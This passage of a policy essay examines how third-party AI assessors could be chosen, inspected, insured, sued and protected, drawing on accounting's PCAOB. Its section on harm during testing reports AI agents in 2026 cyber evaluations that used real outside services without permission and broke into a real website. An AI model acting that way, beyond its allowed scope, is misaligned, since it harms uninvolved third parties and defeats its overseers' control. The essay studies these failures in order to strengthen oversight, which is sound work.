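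Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." Competitors have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in easy audits, and the accord gives none of them access to another company's records. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

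Audit firms quickly objected that the accord does not define a qualified or independent assessor. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and an independent review of each assessor's quality. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

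Both firms sell this kind of work, and rules modelled on their profession might exclude a small nonprofit that is better at finding dangerous behaviour in a model. Desai partly allows for this, writing that both technical evaluators and assurance professionals are needed and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

The signatories have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. If they keep to this timetable, they will choose their auditors before they finish the standards for the controls those auditors will examine. An early contract may therefore need a clause that lets the auditor widen its work once the standards exist.

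### Would competition make assessors better?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise and perspectives than a purely internal review. Supporters of IVOs expect private organisations to recruit specialists and revise their tests faster than a government agency could. Several competing organisations might also find faults that a single official test would miss.

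Supporters also rely on assessors' concern for their reputations. The Transparency Coalition argues that one case of fraud can destroy an auditor, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after it approved Enron's accounts. But the threat of ruin did not make Andersen report the fraud before investors lost their money, although it may well have made other firms more careful.

Critics fear that developers will choose the most lenient independent verification organisation (IVO), particularly if a favourable finding brings legal protection. Suppose a developer faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost it $10 billion in damages. Full protection from those claims would be worth about $10 million a year. If a strict IVO had a 30% chance of refusing approval and a lenient one always approved, the lenient one would be worth $3 million a year more to the developer, which could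 easily exceed the price of the audit.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The Transparency Coalition describes the enacted law only as a way to set standards. Section 112 of the federal draft gives immunity to the IVO, not the developer, so it avoids the strongest form of this incentive. A developer might still use a favourable report in court as evidence that it had taken care.

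Competition can reward strict assessors only if someone who values strictness can recognise them. The federal draft makes this difficult because customers and investors would not normally see the reports. The developer would be the best-informed buyer, but would also gain the most from a lenient finding. CAISI would see every report, but if six developers qualified and each had two audits a year, it would receive only 12 reports a year, or four from each IVO if there were three. That is far too few to tell a lenient IVO from one with safer clients.

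In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published the same day as its survey of proposals, CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people, and could overlook the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. The alternatives it lists include a single independent testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators who work inside the companies. A single body would prevent developers from choosing a lenient assessor, but its blind spots would affect every finding.

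Congress could keep several private IVOs but have CAISI assign and pay them, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that developers don't choose their own. Developers would object that an assigned IVO might lack the right expertise or have ties to a rival. To address this, CAISI could choose from organisations qualified to assess the kind of model in question, and let a developer reject one only for a documented conflict of interest.

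## Who holds an assessor to account when it gets things wrong?

An assessor can do harm by publishing a careless or dishonest finding, or through the testing itself. A bad finding hurts those who trusted it, such as a hospital that bought a chatbot because a laboratory had approved it. Testing can also hurt people who have never heard of the assessor. For example, an AI agent whose hacking skills are being tested can attack the wrong target. Accountants seldom faced this second problem, because checking invoices rarely damages anyone's property.

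### Harm done during testing

*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes two incidents in which AI agents reached real systems while being tested on how well they could break into simulated networks. One took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the other at Irregular, a private company that tests models for several developers.

| | AISI | Irregular |
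|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Switched on deliberately | Left open by mistake |
| What the agents knew | Which networks they could attack, but not what they could do online | That they supposedly had no internet access |
| What OpenAI's models did | Used real outside accounts and services without permission | Broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's |
| When OpenAI heard | 3 August, six days after AISI noticed | 29 July |

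AISI counted 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI ended the tests, shut off access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Irregular paused its evaluations too. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the choice of a name that belonged to a real domain to human oversight.

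The testers designed the environments and wrote the instructions, so they bear much of the responsibility. But the agents were also running with reduced safeguards, which evaluators need to see what a model can do at its worst. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests for internet access or lower safeguards. It also promised to set expectations for isolation, monitoring and when to stop. This suggests it had previously left at least some of this to the testers.

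All these accounts come from organisations that were involved. When a self-driving car crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which neither built nor tested the car, can investigate. AI testing appears to have no equivalent investigator. The owner of the website that OpenAI's model broke into had no contract with OpenAI or Irregular, and OpenAI did not mention compensation. To seek damages, the owner might have to sue both and let a court divide the blame.

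### How financial auditing deals with bad audits

Accountants have the most developed system for catching bad findings. Until 2002, American firms that audited public companies mostly reviewed one another's work. Congress changed this after the collapse of Enron, which had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion in accounts that Arthur Andersen had approved. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors.

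A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. They choose most audits by risk and some at random, then read the files to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. If not, they record a deficiency, though the company's accounts may still have been correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. The inspectors in that report found deficiencies in eight of 64 audits.

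The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, must publish a report on every inspection. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) says this requirement is unique among American regulators with inspection powers. Criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls stay private for 12 months, and the board publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. In March 2026 it published its criticisms of one firm for this reason (PCAOB, 2026).

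The board can also fine auditors or bar them from auditing. It took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025 and imposed about $17.6 million in penalties, half the previous year's total, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

### Does inspection improve audits?

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a deficiency:

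| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its progress to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the profession's own Center for Audit Quality, also takes the inspection figures as a sign of progress, but warns that they were never meant as a full assessment of a firm.

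The post on CLS Blue Sky Blog offers a less flattering explanation. The combined rate for the first four firms in the table, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in a year, although the earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14% and 17%. Meanwhile the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board and cut the PCAOB's budget. The board had dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July. One possible reason is that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. The post concedes that this is speculation, because the law keeps those exchanges secret.

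The figures call for caution for other reasons too. When rates fell in 2024, the PCAOB announced the improvement in a press release and published a staff study of the causes. By the time of the post, it had published nothing similar about the much larger fall in 2025. The Big Four's rate had also risen earlier, from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The rate alone doesn't show whether audits got worse during those two years of regular inspection or inspectors got stricter.

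*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites better evidence from a study that found higher-quality audits among auditors the PCAOB could inspect than among those it could not. The auditors it could not inspect mostly audited foreign companies in the American market, so differences between countries could explain part of the gap.

Inspection has not ended audit failures. Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) describes a lawsuit and a congressional report whose allegations include forged documents, an attempted bribe and a bank that failed weeks after a clean audit. On balance, inspection probably improves audits, but nobody has measured well how much.

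### What an AI inspector would examine

PCAOB inspectors check whether an auditor's evidence supported its opinion, which is easier than checking whether the opinion was true. An inspector of AI assessors could do the same without waiting for agreement on the best test. For example, three weeks of queries to one model can't support a conclusion that a whole company is safe, whichever queries the assessor chose.

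| Taken from the assessor's files | Faults it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The contract, the fee and other sales to the client | Dependence on the client, or a scope that avoids a known problem |
| Logs of every test run, including discarded ones | Selective reporting, or tests that nobody ran |
| The model version and the dates of testing | A finding about a different product from the one on sale |
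| A sample of graded answers | A grader that was too lenient |
| Drafts, with the client's comments | Conclusions softened at the client's request |
| The design of the test environment | Poor isolation, or no plan for stopping a test and warning outsiders |

In New York, an inspector would have seen from the logs alone that a bias audit's applicant scores came from a random-number function. The last row would let the same inspector look for the kind of weaknesses behind the July 2026 incidents before they hurt anyone.

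An inspector should also compare files from different clients. American accountants already do this for SOC 2 reports on data security. Software now automates much of the audit work behind those reports, and *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) reports concern that some firms rely on it too much. If two clients with different risks get identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures, the auditor has probably not thought about either client. Guidance from May 2026 says that one file is often too few, and that reviewers who see warning signs should usually pull about five, from different partners.

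Even five files can miss a lot. If a tenth of an assessor's audits are deficient and the inspector picks files at random, the chance of finding at least one bad audit is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

With 64 files, as at each of the Big Four, the figure is 99.9%. Few AI assessors produce that many reports, but this makes it easier to inspect those that examine frontier developers, because an inspector could read everything they finished in a year.

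SOC 2 reviews are covered by peer review, in which accountants check one another's work. Firms in the American programme must be reviewed every three years, according to the *Peer Review Summary* (2025) from the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. Peer review is cheaper than a public inspectorate, and the reviewers know the work. But they also share an interest in the profession's reputation, so their reviews need checking too. The AICPA sends experts to recheck some of their conclusions. New York's Peer Review Oversight Committee (2026), part of the state's licensing authority, can refer firms for professional discipline and reports that a rule change let it make significantly more referrals in 2025.

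### Suing the assessor

An inspectorate can punish a careless assessor, but it doesn't usually compensate the people who relied on the report, so they have to go to court for that. Fathom describes the liability of AI assessors as almost entirely unresolved, so the best guide is how courts have handled claims against accountants.

A client can sue its assessor for breach of contract, but the client usually wanted the favourable finding, and the loss falls on somebody else. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on a rubber importer's balance sheet, which auditors had certified, and the importer went bankrupt. New York's highest court held that the lender, which had no contract with the auditors, could sue them for fraud but not for negligence. The judges feared that one careless mistake would otherwise expose an auditor to unlimited claims from any number of people. Many American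 states have since allowed negligence claims by a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on the work.

Suppose a laboratory wrongly reports that a triage chatbot misses few emergencies. Under the 1931 rule, a hospital that bought the product could not recover damages from a laboratory that was merely careless. Under the later approach, it might recover them if the laboratory knew the report was meant for that hospital. A patient whom the chatbot sent home never relied on the report, so the patient would have to argue that someone who vouches for a product's safety owes a duty to the people it may injure. In the breast-implant case, French and German courts disagreed about how far that duty went.

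Anyone who sues an assessor must also show what a competent one would have done, which is hard without settled standards of practice. An inspectorate's published findings could help, because they would describe the faults that professionals consider unacceptable.

Liability may change which questions assessors are willing to answer. Suppose a developer offers $500,000 for a judgement on whether its safeguards are adequate, and the assessor sees a 1% chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit over its answer. The expected loss is $1 million, twice the fee. If the developer instead asks, for the same fee, whether its safety committee met before each release, the chance of such a lawsuit might be 0.05% and the expected loss $50,000. A prudent assessor would refuse the first job and take the second, so the public would learn reliably that the committee met, which hardly matters, but not whether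 the safeguards are adequate.

A narrow question can still matter. Raji and colleagues recommend asking whether an advertising platform violates a specific part of the Fair Housing Act instead of asking "Is there bias?" The narrower question is precise enough to answer, and the answer matters to people looking for a home. The problem arises when an assessor picks a question because nobody could prove the answer wrong.

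A law could reduce this pressure by making assessors liable for careless work but not for honest conclusions that turn out to be wrong. It could also cap damages for carelessness but not for deliberate falsehood. The immunity in the federal draft bill goes much further than either measure. Even with a cap, someone has to decide whether an assessor looked hard enough before it called the safeguards adequate, so assessors would still have some incentive to choose easy questions.

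### Insurance

Insurance makes it more likely that a small assessor can pay for its mistakes. It could also add oversight, since an insurer that expects to cover those mistakes has reason to ask how an assessor works before insuring it, and to charge careless assessors more. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that the field needs specialist cover "built for the profession" instead of general policies for professional errors.

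Insurers set prices from past claims, but there have been few against AI assessors so far, and unsettled law makes it hard to predict what a court would award. A disaster could also produce claims against many policies at once if several assessors had used the same faulty test. Insured assessors have less to fear from a lawsuit, so insurers normally make the policyholder bear part of each loss. Accredited certifiers and European notified bodies generally have to carry insurance already, but most AI assessors are neither.

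### Registers, complaints and second assessments

A public register of audits would help expose unpublished reports, which neither lawsuits nor inspections catch well. Fathom suggests the infrastructure of clinical trials, including their registries, as a model. If assessors had to record each assessment when it began, with the product, the scope and the expected date, readers would notice when a result never appeared. Such a register would have revealed the New York bias audits that employers paid for but never posted. California's new register will not do this because it lists auditors rather than audits. Entries for unreleased models could be kept sealed until launch, since developers might object to revealing them earlier.

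Information about assessors' failures is scattered. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a public incident database, names Irregular as the company that managed the tests. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. A buyer could learn of the incident from this entry, but would need a better source to judge how far the assessor was at fault.

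Complaints can direct inspectors to problems they would otherwise miss. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes did at their next inspection, and they propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms. But some groups complain less than others. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report bad street conditions. People harmed by AI may also not know it harmed them, as the near absence of complaints about hiring tools in New York suggests. A board that relied on complaints would therefore need random inspections as well.

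Repeat assessment by a second assessor checks the finding itself, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. It is expensive, so a board would order it only for a sample of assessments, and the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the lenient reports that go undetected. Suppose a lenient report brings an assessor an extra $50,000 in business. If the board repeats one assessment in ten, and the second assessor exposes half of the lenient reports it checks, a lenient assessor has a 5% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $1 million to make leniency unprofitable. The PCAOB's penalties in 2025 averaged about $476,000 per disciplinary action. Losing the right to practise would usually cost an assessor far more than a fine of that size.

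Two honest assessors may also disagree, so a different result is a reason to open the first assessor's files rather than proof of misconduct.

### Proposals for an oversight board

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues make one of the earliest detailed cases for an AI equivalent of the PCAOB. They compared audit systems in fields from organic food to nursing homes. In every scheme where the audited party chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor needed some form of accreditation, but AI auditors faced no such requirement. They warn that an audit may be little better than a company's review of itself if the company picks the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

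The board proposed by Raji and colleagues would sit inside a public agency or stand alone as a public-interest institution. It would set the scope and standards of audits and monitor the auditors. It could discipline auditors who broke the rules, and it could require all auditors to rotate between clients and bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit. The researchers also see advantages in letting a regulator choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund.

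The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. But auditors learn a client's systems over time, and a new auditor at a large platform might spend months working out where the data is.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that publishing more standards can do harm, because inconsistent ones multiply and companies ignore them. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods as AI changes. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board both writes standards and inspects auditors, so one institution could do both for AI. But a board that inspects against its own standards may be slow to notice that a standard is bad, which is a reason to separate the two jobs.

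Cost is an obvious objection. In American accounting, a levy on public companies and brokers pays for most of the PCAOB's work. Large AI developers could easily afford a similar levy, but assessors would still have to do the paperwork, which would be a greater burden for a five-person firm than for EY. The board could inspect small firms less often, as the PCAOB does, and concentrate on assessments where errors could do the most damage.

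Capture is a more serious worry, and the PCAOB shows how it might happen. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, though the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced most of the board's members. By July 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, a major law firm was telling audit firms that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings. These events show that a new administration can change a supervisor's leadership and resources within months, leaving everyone who relies on its reports to guess whether the reports still mean the same thing. None of this proves that the board has become more lenient.

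The law could require an AI board to publish how many findings it dropped between the draft and final versions of each report, and how its members voted. Both are confidential at the PCAOB. The post on CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors about changes to the draft findings, and that Congress might explore how the members voted.

Speed matters more for AI assessments than for financial audits. The results of the PCAOB's 2025 inspections came out in August 2026, by which time a developer might have replaced its model more than once. A finding about a particular test would probably come too late to be useful, but an assessor's habits change more slowly than the models do. If an inspector found that an assessor discarded inconvenient test runs, buyers would still want to know a year later. The board would need the power to warn of urgent faults before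 it finished its report.

### Protecting assessors who find faults

Assessors also need protection from the companies they examine, especially when they work without permission. Raji and colleagues list several examples. Researchers at New York University who studied Facebook's advertising system received a cease-and-desist order. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had been investigating it. A company can stop an investigation without winning in court, because a small nonprofit may run out of money first.

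A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for AI, in which developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. According to Fathom, Rumman Chowdhury thinks protecting independent evaluators from legal action is one of the most useful things lawmakers could do. A statute would be stronger than a promise, which a developer could withdraw after an embarrassing report.

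Assessors can be protected and still be held to account, because protection and accountability mostly concern different claimants. A safe harbour should stop the assessed party from suing over the examination or an honest finding. It need not affect claims by buyers who relied on a careless report, or by strangers injured by a test. If a laboratory reports that a triage chatbot misses 18 of 200 emergencies, the vendor should not be able to sue because the figure hurt its sales. Both the vendor and its customers should be able to sue if the laboratory made the figure up.

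An assessor could lose the protection if it collected more personal data than it needed, published a dangerous flaw before the developer had a reasonable time to fix it, or kept no record of its tests. To keep the protection when testing hacking skills, an assessor might also have to isolate its tests from real systems and immediately notify anyone affected. A promise from OpenAI could not have bound the owner of the website that OpenAI's model attacked during Irregular's tests, and a statute should not limit that owner's rights either.

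A safe harbour would not stop quieter retaliation, such as a developer hiring someone else next year. Financial regulation partly addresses this problem. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor over accounting or the scope of the audit, and ask that auditor to state publicly whether the disclosure is accurate. Under a similar rule for AI, developers could still drop an evaluator after an unwelcome finding, but they would have to disclose the dispute.
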